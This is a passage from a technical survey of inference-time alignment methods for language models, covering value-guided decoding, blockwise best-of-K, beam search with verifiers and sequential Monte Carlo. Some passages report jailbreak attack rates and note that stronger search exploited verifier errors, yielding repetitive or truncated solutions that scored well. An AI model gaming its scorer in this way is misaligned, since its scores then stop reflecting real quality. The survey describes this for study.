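Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, compared implicit and explicit values on writing positive film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. They trained both kinds from the smallest GPT-2 model, using DPO for the implicit values and regression for the explicit ones, and used them to guide three larger GPT-2 models token by token. The next table shows the average score from the reward model that generated the training preferences.

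| Task and guided model | No guidance | Implicit values | Explicit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 Medium | 1.80 | 4.48 | 2.73 |
| Reviews, GPT-2 Large | 1.98 | 4.69 | 2.91 |
| Reviews, GPT-2 XL | 1.67 | 4.47 | 2.57 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Medium | −2.67 | −2.63 | −2.63 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −1.86 | −1.47 | −1.78 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 XL | −0.89 | −0.60 | −0.84 |

On reviews, the implicit values improved the score about three times as much as the explicit ones. On summaries, the implicit values did clearly better with the two larger models but barely better with GPT-2 Medium. The explicit values did better when Liu and colleagues used the values to rank short chunks of text instead of single tokens.

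Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that consistency explains the advantage of implicit values at single tokens. That explanation doesn't fully fit this experiment, because the ratio is consistent only when its denominator is the model being guided. Here, the denominator was the smallest GPT-2 model and the guided models were larger. The two kinds of value also had different training losses, so the advantage may not come from consistency.

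*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) uses the ratio greedily, picking at each step the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. If nothing else restricted the choice of token, the ratio for the whole response would never end below 1, for the same reason that greedy steering with exact average values has a floor.

Even so, Berdoz and colleagues report that using the ratio without restriction typically produces degenerate text. A word the sentence needs may be very likely under both models, which gives it a ratio near 1, while a rare token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100. The method therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the DPO model's top choice.

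With this filter, it had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of four models and six preference datasets. On the UltraFeedback dataset with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 2.21, compared with 0.68 for greedy decoding from the DPO model. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO.

In a study with 502 human judgements across four comparisons, people preferred the method to greedy decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time. If the judgements were divided equally among the comparisons, this lead over 50% is only about two standard errors. These experiments show that the ratio is informative about single tokens, but they don't test the effect of consistency, because none of the alternatives used a regressed value function.

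A consistent estimate can still be wrong. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models on the same data. The implicit models were usually worse at ranking complete responses, especially after paraphrasing or translation, although they did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker ranking to the implicit models' reliance on exact tokens. Training that raises the implicit reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it.

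One experiment provides evidence against the explanation that implicit reward models are weak because they also have to learn to write good responses. The task was to find routes that visit every point of a network once. Implicit reward models never generated a correct route, but they distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than explicit reward models did.

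### Accuracy measures that aren't enough

The guarantees above require every estimate to have a small relative error. Developers more often measure an average error, which can be tiny even when guidance fails.

Suppose the base model writes 40 random bits and only one secret string earns a reward. The exact value of a correct prefix of $h$ bits is $2^{h-40}$, and every other prefix has a value of 0. Rohatgi and colleagues consider an estimate that is 0 for the first 20 bits and exact from then on. Its additive error, the difference from the exact value, is at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. But it gives no guidance for the first 20 bits, so a sampler would need about a million attempts to get them right.

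The error looks small only because the values are small. At the start of the response, the exact value is $2^{-40}$, one millionth of the largest error. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an additive error can be enough if it is small relative to this starting value and the developer knows roughly what that value is.

Measuring relative error doesn't solve the problem if the error is averaged over the base model's text, because large errors can be concentrated in prefixes that the base model rarely writes. In a second 40-bit construction, the average relative error is about one in a million, but the estimate contains no information about a response that should appear half the time.

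Mean squared error on the reward scale, the usual measure for $Q = \beta \log V_{\exp}$, has a similar weakness. At $\beta = 0.01$, an error of 0.1 in $Q$ changes a token's weight by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If such errors affect 1% of prefixes, they add only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small mean squared error isn't enough in general, even when it is small on text from both the base model and the tilted distribution.

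### Values trained on one kind of text and used on another

Most value functions learn from responses that the base model wrote, but guidance steers generation away from such responses. In the A, B, C example, the steered sampler generates only valid prefixes, while the base model generates 20 tokens without a C only about 0.03% of the time. A training set of 10,000 base-model responses would therefore contain about three valid prefixes of that length.

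A natural remedy is to guide the model, train on the text it produces, and repeat. Q♯'s second round of data collection does this, and *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL in July 2026) builds its method, Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), around it. IVR first samples four responses per prompt from the base model, scores each with a reward model, and trains a value function on the scores as CD-FUDGE does. The second round repeats these steps with responses guided by the first value function.

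The new data cover more of the text that matters, but they also change what the value function estimates. In the first round, it estimates the expected reward when the base model finishes the response from a given prefix. In the second round, the guided model finishes the response instead.

In the two-token toy example at $\beta = 0.25$, even exact values change between rounds. In the first round, A has a value of 0.5, so the guided model starts with A 40% of the time. That model nearly always follows A with another A, so in the second round the value of A rises to 0.98 and the new guided model starts with A 82% of the time. This overshoots the optimal rate of 72% because the second-round values don't subtract the KL cost of steering the second token. The second round still raises the regularized objective from 0.688 to 0.734, close to the maximum of 0.741.

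Liu and colleagues compared IVR with ARGS, Value Augmented Sampling and a regressed value function they call FUDGE. The next table shows average rewards when the values ranked blocks of text. The summarization model had three billion parameters, the dialogue model had eight billion, and each value function had about one billion.

| Value function | Summarization reward | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|
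| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| IVR, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round of training accounts for most of IVR's lead on dialogue but only about a third of its lead over Value Augmented Sampling on summarization. More data alone probably doesn't explain the dialogue result, because adding a fifth base-model response per prompt to the first round helped only slightly. A third round raised the reward only to 3.15.

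IVR also did best when the values reweighted the model's probabilities, which is closer to stepwise guidance. On dialogue, at a KL divergence of 0.3, it reached a reward of 1.75, compared with 1.5 for Value Augmented Sampling and 1.3 for FUDGE. On summarization, the rewards of the other guided methods fell once the divergence passed 0.4. Their values may have become less reliable further from the base model's text, but reweighting by average values can lower the reward even when the values are exact.

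GPT-4 judged IVR's dialogue responses better than the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO, 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 64.9% for FUDGE. IVR used half as much training computation as DPO but eight times as much as the other two guided methods, so this comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of training on guided text.

Two further tests suggest that a value function can work well on text from a model other than the one it was trained on. A value function trained on responses from a three-billion-parameter Llama model raised that model's reward by 11.8. It also raised the reward of a one-billion-parameter model by 11.5 and that of an eight-billion-parameter model by 12.8.

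The other test measured how often models responded safely to prompts designed to get around their safety training. Liu and colleagues trained one value function on text from a safety-trained Llama model and another on text from a version with that training removed.

| Guided model | No guidance | Values from the safety-trained model | Values from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
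| Uncensored | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The value function trained on the uncensored model's responses worked better on both models, even though one trained on the safety-trained model's own text should have matched that model's responses more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's responses were more varied and so gave the value function more to learn from. On the safety-trained model, the two value functions differed by only about three responses in the 200-prompt test.

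## Choosing in blocks and looking ahead

A decoder that scores every token has to do so before the consequences of each choice are visible, and each new estimate can add an error. Choosing whole blocks of text reduces both problems. The decoder scores the text after a clause or a line of reasoning is complete, and with 32-token blocks, a 400-token response takes 13 decisions instead of 400. There are too many possible blocks to score them all, so these methods sample a few candidates and choose among them.

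### Blockwise best-of-K

In the version Mudgal and colleagues propose, the base model generates $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each from the current prefix. A prefix scorer rates the $K$ extended prefixes, and the program keeps the highest-rated one. This repeats until a chosen block ends the response.

If a block of $M$ tokens covers the full response, there is only one round, and the method is ordinary best-of-$K$ when the score is the true reward. If $M = 1$ and $K$ is very large, the candidates include every token the base model can produce, so the method becomes greedy steering.

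The next table shows the expected reward in the two-token toy example, using exact average values.

| $K$ | Blocks of one token | Blocks of two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Very large | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With one-token blocks, a response starts with A only if all $K$ candidates are A, because B has the higher average value. Sampling more than two candidates therefore lowers the reward, even though every value is exact. Two-token blocks avoid this because the reward is available before the program chooses. A longer block helps only if it reaches the point where the consequences of the choice appear, as in Shin and colleagues' $k$-token condition.

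### The KL cost of each block

Suppose we rank everything the base model might write from worst (0) to best (1). The best of $K$ samples has rank $u$ with density $K u^{K-1}$, so if there are no ties its divergence from the base model is

$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \log\big(K u^{K-1}\big)\, du = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

Ties make the divergence smaller, so this is an upper bound in general. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) credits it to 2024 work by Beirami and colleagues and by Mroueh. Divergences add up along a response, so for a response of $L$ tokens the blockwise method has

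$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil\right] \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right).$$

For a response of 96 tokens, the bound gives these figures:

| Block length $M$ | Blocks | $K$ | Bound on KL | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 50 | 2.93 | 4,800 |
| 32 | 3 | 6 | 2.88 | 576 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.32 | 192 |
| 1 | 96 | 2 | 18.5 | 192 |

The first two rows have almost the same bound, but the second uses 12% as many tokens. The rewards can be similar too. Suppose the reward is the sum of three independent, normally distributed contributions, one from each block. Choosing the best of 6 for each block raises the total by 2.19 standard deviations on average, and choosing the best of 50 complete responses raises it by 2.25. The blockwise method can combine good blocks from different candidates, while best-of-50 needs a single response that is good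 throughout.

### The controlled-decoding measurements

Mudgal and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. The base model and the prefix scorer were both PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. The tasks were to write longer replies on Reddit, to make dialogue more helpful and harmless, and to summarize Reddit posts. For the last two, the measure was how often a larger PaLM 2 model rated the steered response above the base model's. Mudgal and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence from the base model, up to 10. For best-of-$K$ and the blockwise methods they used the upper bounds above, which can overstate but not understate how far those methods move from the base model.

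When the reward was reply length, tokenwise steering gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than the training methods DPO and IPO. Blockwise steering with the CD-Q scorer did better still and matched best-of-$K$. With $K = 6$, it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-$K$ with $K = 50$, which is about an eightfold reduction in $K$. Mudgal and colleagues report a reduction of up to tenfold. Blockwise steering with the noisier CD-FUDGE scorer did much worse.

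On helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise steering improved little on the training methods. Both blockwise versions raised the win rate substantially, but neither matched best-of-$K$. On summarization, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-$K$. The gap may arise because the prefix scorers are weaker than the reward model, which best-of-$K$ uses directly. When Mudgal and colleagues tested which of two finished responses people had preferred, the prefix scorers were right 63% of the time and the reward model 71%.

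Shorter blocks generally gave worse trade-offs on the helpfulness task. Mudgal and colleagues tried blocks of up to 32 tokens, since longer ones would lose the efficiency advantage. Without retraining, the scorer also performed about as well as best-of-$K$ on larger PaLM 2 models.

Combining blockwise steering with a DPO-trained model reduced the number of samples further. At a divergence of about 5, half of it from DPO, the combination needed $K = 8$, while blockwise steering alone needed $K = 32$ for a similar result.

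Two tests held the number of parallel samples fixed. On reply length, blockwise steering beat best-of-$K$ applied to a DPO model at $K = 4$, 8 and 16, and its margin grew with $K$. On helpfulness at $K = 4$, with both methods starting from the DPO model, the two methods tied. Length unusually favours blockwise steering, because each block that doesn't end the reply makes it longer. Whatever the reward, a blockwise system can start showing text to the user after $M$ tokens, whereas best-of-$K$ has to finish every response first.

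### Newer comparisons with best-of-N

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) compared blockwise selection with best-of-30 at equal token budgets, using eight models of about seven or eight billion parameters. Each response had four blocks, and the uniform schedule sampled 30 candidates for each block. "Decay" schedules, such as 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates, sampled more for the earlier blocks, and "growth" schedules reversed the order. GPT-4.1 judged the results against each model's unsteered responses. The table averages the reported win rates over the eight models and, for decay and growth, over three schedules each.

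| Task | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing in blocks, which adds 4 to 8 points. Moving effort to the opening adds only 1.2 to 1.6 more. The mathematics figures measure a judge's preferences rather than accuracy, and the judge was told to prefer the longer, more detailed answer when both were correct. Even with the decay schedules, the judge preferred the unsteered mathematics answers more than half the time for three of the eight models.

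*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a strong 2025 reward model. CBS and CARDS choose segments of text, while ARGS chooses single tokens. The attack rate is the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the attacker supplied the beginning of the response. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness. Times are for 100 MMLU-Pro questions.

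| Method | Attack rate | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| CBS | 34.9% | 8.39 | 90.5% | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 91.8% | 50.3% | 528 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% | 1,293 |

Best-of-64 had the best result in every quality column, although some of its leads were within the variation between runs. It took less time than CBS, so extra computation can't explain its lead over CBS. CARDS came close to best-of-64 in well under half the time. With a three-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, both segment methods allowed fewer successful attacks than best-of-64, while ARGS reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%.

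Best-of-N can also reduce accuracy when it draws too many samples. Lin and Zhang increased the number of samples from 2 to 48 on MMLU-Pro validation questions. The reward kept rising, but accuracy rose at first and then fell.

### Exhaustive lookahead

Choosing a block commits the program to every token in it. With lookahead, the program scores the prefixes $d$ tokens ahead, takes only the first token of the best one, and then looks ahead again. If it considers every possible continuation, it rates a prefix by

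$$V_d(x, y_{1:h}) = \max_{y_{h+1:h+d}} V_{\text{avg}}(x, y_{1:h+d}).$$

When $d$ reaches the end of the response, $V_d$ is the best-case value. In the toy example, looking two tokens ahead from the start is enough to find AA. For the regularized goal, a program can replace the maximum with the soft Bellman equation over the same $d$ steps. This gives the exact exponential value once $d$ reaches the end.

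Like scoring every possible block, looking ahead $d$ tokens means scoring $n^d$ continuations, where $n$ is the number of candidate tokens per step. Even 20 candidates give about 10 trillion continuations of 10 tokens. The depth needed can also grow with the length of the response. In Rohatgi and colleagues' 20-bit example, where beam search fails at widths up to 512, lookahead identifies the better first bit only at a depth of 12, which means scoring 4,096 prefixes. Every two bits added to the response require one more level of lookahead, which doubles the number of prefixes. Mudgal and colleagues kept their search depth at one because of the computation that deeper search requires.

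Lookahead takes less compute if it follows one probable continuation from each candidate instead of every continuation. The compute then grows linearly with depth, but a single continuation can easily miss the rare good ending that makes a prefix valuable.

### Pruning by partial scores

Another way to save computation is to start many responses and drop the weakest along the way. Yang (2025), in *Greedy Selection under Independent Increments*, considers $N$ candidates with independent, identically distributed score histories, where each change in a candidate's score is independent of its earlier changes. The selection rule must keep a fixed number of candidates at each checkpoint and one at the end. Yang proves that keeping the highest current scores maximizes the expected final score, even among rules that use the whole history.

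The proof pairs the survivors of the greedy rule with those of any other rule by rank, and gives both members of each pair the same later changes in score. Swapping changes between candidates doesn't alter the overall distribution, because the changes are independent and identically distributed. The greedy survivors start each stage with scores at least as high as their partners', so they also end it at least as high.

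Pruning reduces the expected gain as well as the number of tokens. If two candidates have normally distributed changes and the program drops the lower one halfway through, it generates 75% of the tokens needed to finish both and keeps 71% of the expected gain.

Real partial scores often violate the independence assumption, because a candidate's current text affects how much its score can still change. In a toy example, two partial responses start with A and two with B. The program keeps two of the four, has the base model finish each one, and returns the better result.

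| Candidates kept | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| B and B | 0.60 |
| A and A | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0.80 |

Pruning by exact average values keeps both Bs, the worst choice. As in controlled decoding, the average ignores the useful variation after A.

Early scores can also be poor predictors. On 50 prompts, Quamar and colleagues found that the correlation between a reward model's partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Scores varied most between candidates in the first block, so the researchers' decay schedules concentrate on the point where there is most to gain but the score is least reliable.

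He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, study a beam search that prunes partial responses by the model's own probabilities and uses a reward model to choose among the final survivors. Best-of-N, like whole-response rejection sampling, can need exponentially many samples as responses get longer, while their beam search needs only polynomially many. Their method ignores tokens that appear rarely among the samples, which reduces the samples needed per prefix from order $C^2$ to roughly $C$, where $1/C$ is the probability of the least likely token in the best response. In simulations, best-of-N lost accuracy rapidly as responses got longer, while beam search lost little.

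The theorem relies on the strong assumption that, at every length $t$, the best response's prefix has a higher average log-probability per token than any other prefix, by a margin $\kappa$. For two prefixes that differ only in their last token, this means the best response's token is at least $e^{\kappa t}$ times as likely as the alternative. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 at the hundredth token. Greedy decoding with exact probabilities would then find the best response without a beam. The probability of the best response's next token also approaches 1 as $t$ grows, so the number of samples best-of-N needs can't keep growing exponentially with length.

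He and colleagues show that without this assumption, a beam of width one can lose the best response at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. Even with the assumption, their bound contains the reward model's error multiplied by a factor that depends on the probability of the whole response, and more search doesn't reduce this term.

### Beam search with learned step verifiers

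For mathematics, developers often train a verifier to score each step of a solution and use it to guide beam search. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* with a PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems. Their verifier estimated the base model's chance of finishing correctly from each step, which is the average value when the reward is 0 or 1. They tried budgets of up to 256 generated solutions.

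Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. On the easiest two of five difficulty levels, beam search got worse with more computation. On the third and fourth, it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest, no method made much progress. When Snell and colleagues chose the method according to difficulty, they nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

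Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead that followed each candidate for one or three more steps. Looking $k$ steps ahead takes $k + 1$ times as much computation, and with equal computation, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods. They think that stronger search exploited the verifier's errors. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

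Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. On GSM8K, search with a step verifier led repeated sampling by over 20 points with one finished solution, fell behind at 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32.

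The next table shows the difference in coverage between beam search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH. The value verifier predicts whether the final answer will be correct, and the step verifier predicts whether each step is correct.

| Difficulty level | Value verifier, 1 solution | Value verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
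| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search did worse than repeated sampling even though it used considerably more computation, generating eight candidate steps for each solution it finished. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value verifier, some step had a candidate that could still lead to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low for the search to keep it.

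However, coverage favours repeated sampling because it doesn't require picking out the correct solution. This may be why Yu and colleagues found the largest deficits on harder problems, while Snell and colleagues, who scored one selected answer, found that beam search helped on such problems.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose an explanation based on random noise. Suppose one of $n$ candidates is right and is better than the others by $\Delta$, and the scorer adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The luckiest wrong candidate gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, which exceeds $\Delta$ once $n$ passes

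$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

This limit is about 8 if $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$ and about 91 if it is three times $\sigma$. Dalal and colleagues conclude that search beyond this limit can do worse than taking a single sample, but that doesn't follow from their model. The right candidate is still more likely than any other to have the top score, so choosing by score always beats choosing at random from the same pool. If a fixed share of the candidates is right, a larger pool makes the top-scoring one more likely to be right. Accuracy can fall below that of a single sample only if the scorer makes systematic errors that favour certain wrong answers.

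Their experiments show how much the scorer matters. With three models of seven or eight billion parameters, beam search guided by the model's own confidence gave no benefit, and at width 4 it lowered the accuracy of two models by 5.4 and 3.9 points. A trained step verifier raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points at the same width. They didn't compare these results with best-of-N or test wider beams.

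### Whether newer verifiers changed the result

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value model on 2.5 million solutions completed by a small DeepSeek reasoning model. They used it to guide the same model on problems from four mathematics competitions. The program extended each partial solution with two candidate blocks, kept the one with the higher value, and took a value-weighted vote among the finished answers. With 256 solutions per problem, unweighted majority voting was right 39.7% of the time.

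| Scorer | Weighted vote without search | Block search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| New value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd, an older step verifier | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math step verifier | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Search therefore still helped at a budget of 256, but only the value model trained on this kind of text gave a clear gain. Search needed the final weighted vote to beat best-of-N, and had no advantage when Wang and colleagues returned the highest-scoring solution instead. When they kept the vote but chose blocks at random, accuracy fell, which confirmed that the value model helped during the search.

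The best block length was 4,096 tokens, out of lengths from 16 to 16,384. Solutions averaged about 11,000 tokens, so the program made only around three choices per solution. Shorter blocks reduced accuracy.

The same value model also guided larger DeepSeek models. Search raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 56.4%, from 50.5% with unweighted majority voting. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less, rising from 59.6% to 61.0%, and on one of the four competitions, AIME 2025, it scored lower with search (59.6%) than with majority voting (67.0%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model's solutions differed too much from those in the value model's training data.

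*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that search guided by a step verifier brought a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model close to the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. This supports the use of verifiers, but it doesn't show whether beam search would beat best-of-N with the same verifier and a larger budget.

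## Resampling and backtracking

Looking ahead delays a choice until more of the text is visible, while sequential Monte Carlo and backtracking choose immediately but can undo the choice later. Sequential Monte Carlo generates several responses in parallel and regularly replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. Backtracking generates a single response and sometimes deletes its last token. With enough computation, both can sample from nearly the right distribution even when the value estimates are off by a constant factor, provided they can check the true reward of a finished response.

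### Copying the promising responses

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is an older statistical method with uses as varied as locating robots. Its partial responses are called particles. In each round, the base model adds one token to each of $N$ particles, and each particle receives the weight

$$w = \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1})},$$

where $\hat V$ is the value estimate. The program then draws $N$ particles for the next round, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to these weights. The weight is the change in value, because earlier rounds have already accounted for the value of the shorter prefix.

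In the two-token toy example at $\beta = 0.25$, the exact exponential value is 19.4 before the first token, 27.8 after A and 11.0 after B. A particle that starts with A therefore has weight 1.43, and one that starts with B has weight 0.57. If two of four particles start with A and two with B, an average of 2.9 of the four particles start with A after resampling. After the second token, AA has weight 1.96 and AB has weight 0.04, so few AB particles survive resampling.

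*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects this use of value estimates to research on "twisted" SMC, including a 2024 paper on language models by Zhao and colleagues. In twisted SMC, developers choose or train the value estimates so that the distribution of partial responses at every length matches, as closely as possible, that of same-length prefixes of responses drawn from the target distribution.

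### Errors from too few particles

SMC isn't exact with a finite number of particles, even if the values are exact. A single particle always survives, whatever its weight, so SMC with $N = 1$ samples from the unsteered base model. With two particles in the toy example, both start with B a quarter of the time, and reweighting can't recover A in those cases. The probability of A after the first resampling is 0.61 instead of the correct 0.72.

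Golowich and colleagues prove that this error grows with length. In their example, the base model writes random bits and each 1 doubles $e^{r/\beta}$, so each bit is 1 with probability 2/3 under the target distribution. The next table shows the results of their formula for a 400-bit response, using exact values.

| Particles | Share of 1s | Total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
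| 1 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 62.7% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.25 |
| 32 | 66.2% | 0.08 |

The number of particles must grow with the square root of the length to keep the distance fixed. Stepwise sampling with the same exact values would have no error.

One repair is to restart some runs. In the two-particle case, the average weight is 1.43 if both particles start with A, 1 if one does, and 0.57 if neither does. If the program keeps each outcome with probability proportional to its average weight and otherwise starts again, the probability of A rises from 0.61 to exactly 0.72. For a whole response, the program keeps a run with probability proportional to the product of the average weights from all rounds.

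Another fix, a variant called SMC-RS, changes the resampling step. It picks a particle at random, extends it by one token, and accepts the result with probability proportional to $w$, repeating until it has $N$ new particles. With one particle, this is stepwise sampling, so it is exact when the values are exact. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, also reduce the computation needed for token-by-token rejection sampling, but their method never revises earlier choices, so its guarantee still has a separate term for value errors.

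### When every copy shares the same mistake

Resampling also reduces variety. Even when all the weights are equal, it copies some particles several times by chance and drops others, and unequal weights speed up this loss. With 32 equally weighted particles and resampling after every token, all the survivors typically descend from a single particle about 60 tokens earlier, so by the end of a 400-token response they would share roughly their first 340 tokens.

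SMC has no better particle left to copy if an early mistake shows up in the values only after all the surviving particles share it. Golowich and colleagues use this to prove a limit on every method that chooses particles at each length without using the values of longer prefixes. In their construction, a token affects the values only at the end of a block, and the rest of the block contains a smaller version of the same problem. A method can either put all its particles on one guess for the first token, which may be wrong, or split them between the guesses and have fewer particles for the smaller problem under each guess.

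The theorem shows that no fixed number of particles is enough for every length, even if every estimate is within a factor of about 20 of the true value. But its lower bound on the required number, $\log H / (4 \log\log H)$, grows slowly and is only about 1.3 for a million tokens. For practical lengths, the square-root growth in the table is a more serious limit on ordinary SMC.

### What SMC guarantees

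The main guarantee from Golowich and colleagues assumes that the estimate for a finished response is its true $e^{r/\beta}$, and that the token-level coverage coefficient $C_{\text{act}}$ is bounded. The distance of SMC's output from the tilted distribution is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \sqrt{\chi^2_h}\right), \qquad \chi^2_h = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V_{\exp}}\right] \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{V_{\exp}}{\hat V}\right] - 1.$$

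The averages in $\chi^2_h$ are over prefixes of length $h$ from the tilted distribution. This term is zero if the estimates are exact or all wrong by the same factor. Large errors are acceptable if they affect only prefixes that are rare in the tilted distribution. A second version of the theorem covers estimates that are much too low at some prefixes. The probability of reaching those prefixes, summed over all lengths, then remains as an error that more particles can't remove.

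For a fixed accuracy, the bound requires a number of particles proportional to $H^2$. In the earlier A, B, C example, where values were 10% too high after every A, guaranteeing a distance of 0.05 at 400 tokens would take about 105 million particles. The corresponding bound for SMC-RS requires about 145,000. These are worst-case bounds, so actual errors may be much smaller.

If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, SMC with restarts does better. It needs a number of particles roughly proportional to $H$, and reducing the error further takes little extra work. The total work is about $H^2$ token extensions, but the program can extend all the particles at once, so each run takes only $H$ rounds.

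### SMC in experiments

To test the theory on a task with known exact values, Golowich and colleagues used one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two prompts. The base distribution is the model's output for the first prompt, and the target is its output for the second. The exact value of a prefix is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts.

In one experiment, the base and target prompts were the same, so the unsteered model already sampled from the target. The researchers then added misleading values that favoured a different style, such as a news article, and faded out towards the end. Across 50 such styles, with 64 tokens and 32 particles, value error and sampling error had a correlation of 0.81. Another experiment used exact values and varied the target prompt. SMC did worse when the target was further from the base distribution, as the theory predicts.

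With imperfect values, SMC also came closer to the target than stepwise sampling or best-of-N, and it improved as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128. But the measure of closeness was weak, because it compared average token log-probabilities under the two prompts, and quite different distributions can have the same averages. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that they used too few particles to match the full distribution.

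They also tested SMC on mathematics problems, using a seven-billion-parameter step verifier to guide a Qwen2.5 model with about one billion parameters. SMC and best-of-32 each produced 32 responses and returned the highest-scoring one. Over 100 trials per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and more accurate on most problems from the AIME competitions. SMC resampled after blocks of 64 or 128 tokens, with each block cut at its last natural break because the verifier was often unreliable mid-sentence or mid-formula.

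The link between value accuracy and performance didn't hold here. When the researchers made the verifier's scores sharper or flatter on ten MATH500 problems, a larger $\chi^2$ error often went with higher answer accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions, though they also remove some correct ones. Losing correct solutions would hurt a method meant to reproduce their whole distribution, but not a user who wants one right answer. The sampling guarantee therefore doesn't explain why SMC helps on these problems.

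### A random walk that can delete tokens

Botta and colleagues had already tried deleting tokens when a learned verifier rejected them, but they had to set rules by hand for when and how often to delete. Rohatgi and colleagues derive the probability of deletion from the values. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty response at the root and complete responses at the ends of the branches. It moves randomly through this tree, adding or deleting one token at a time.

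At the prefix $y_{1:h}$, the possible moves have these weights:

- Adding the token $y_{h+1}$ has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h})\, \hat V(x, y_{1:h+1})$, the same as in stepwise sampling.
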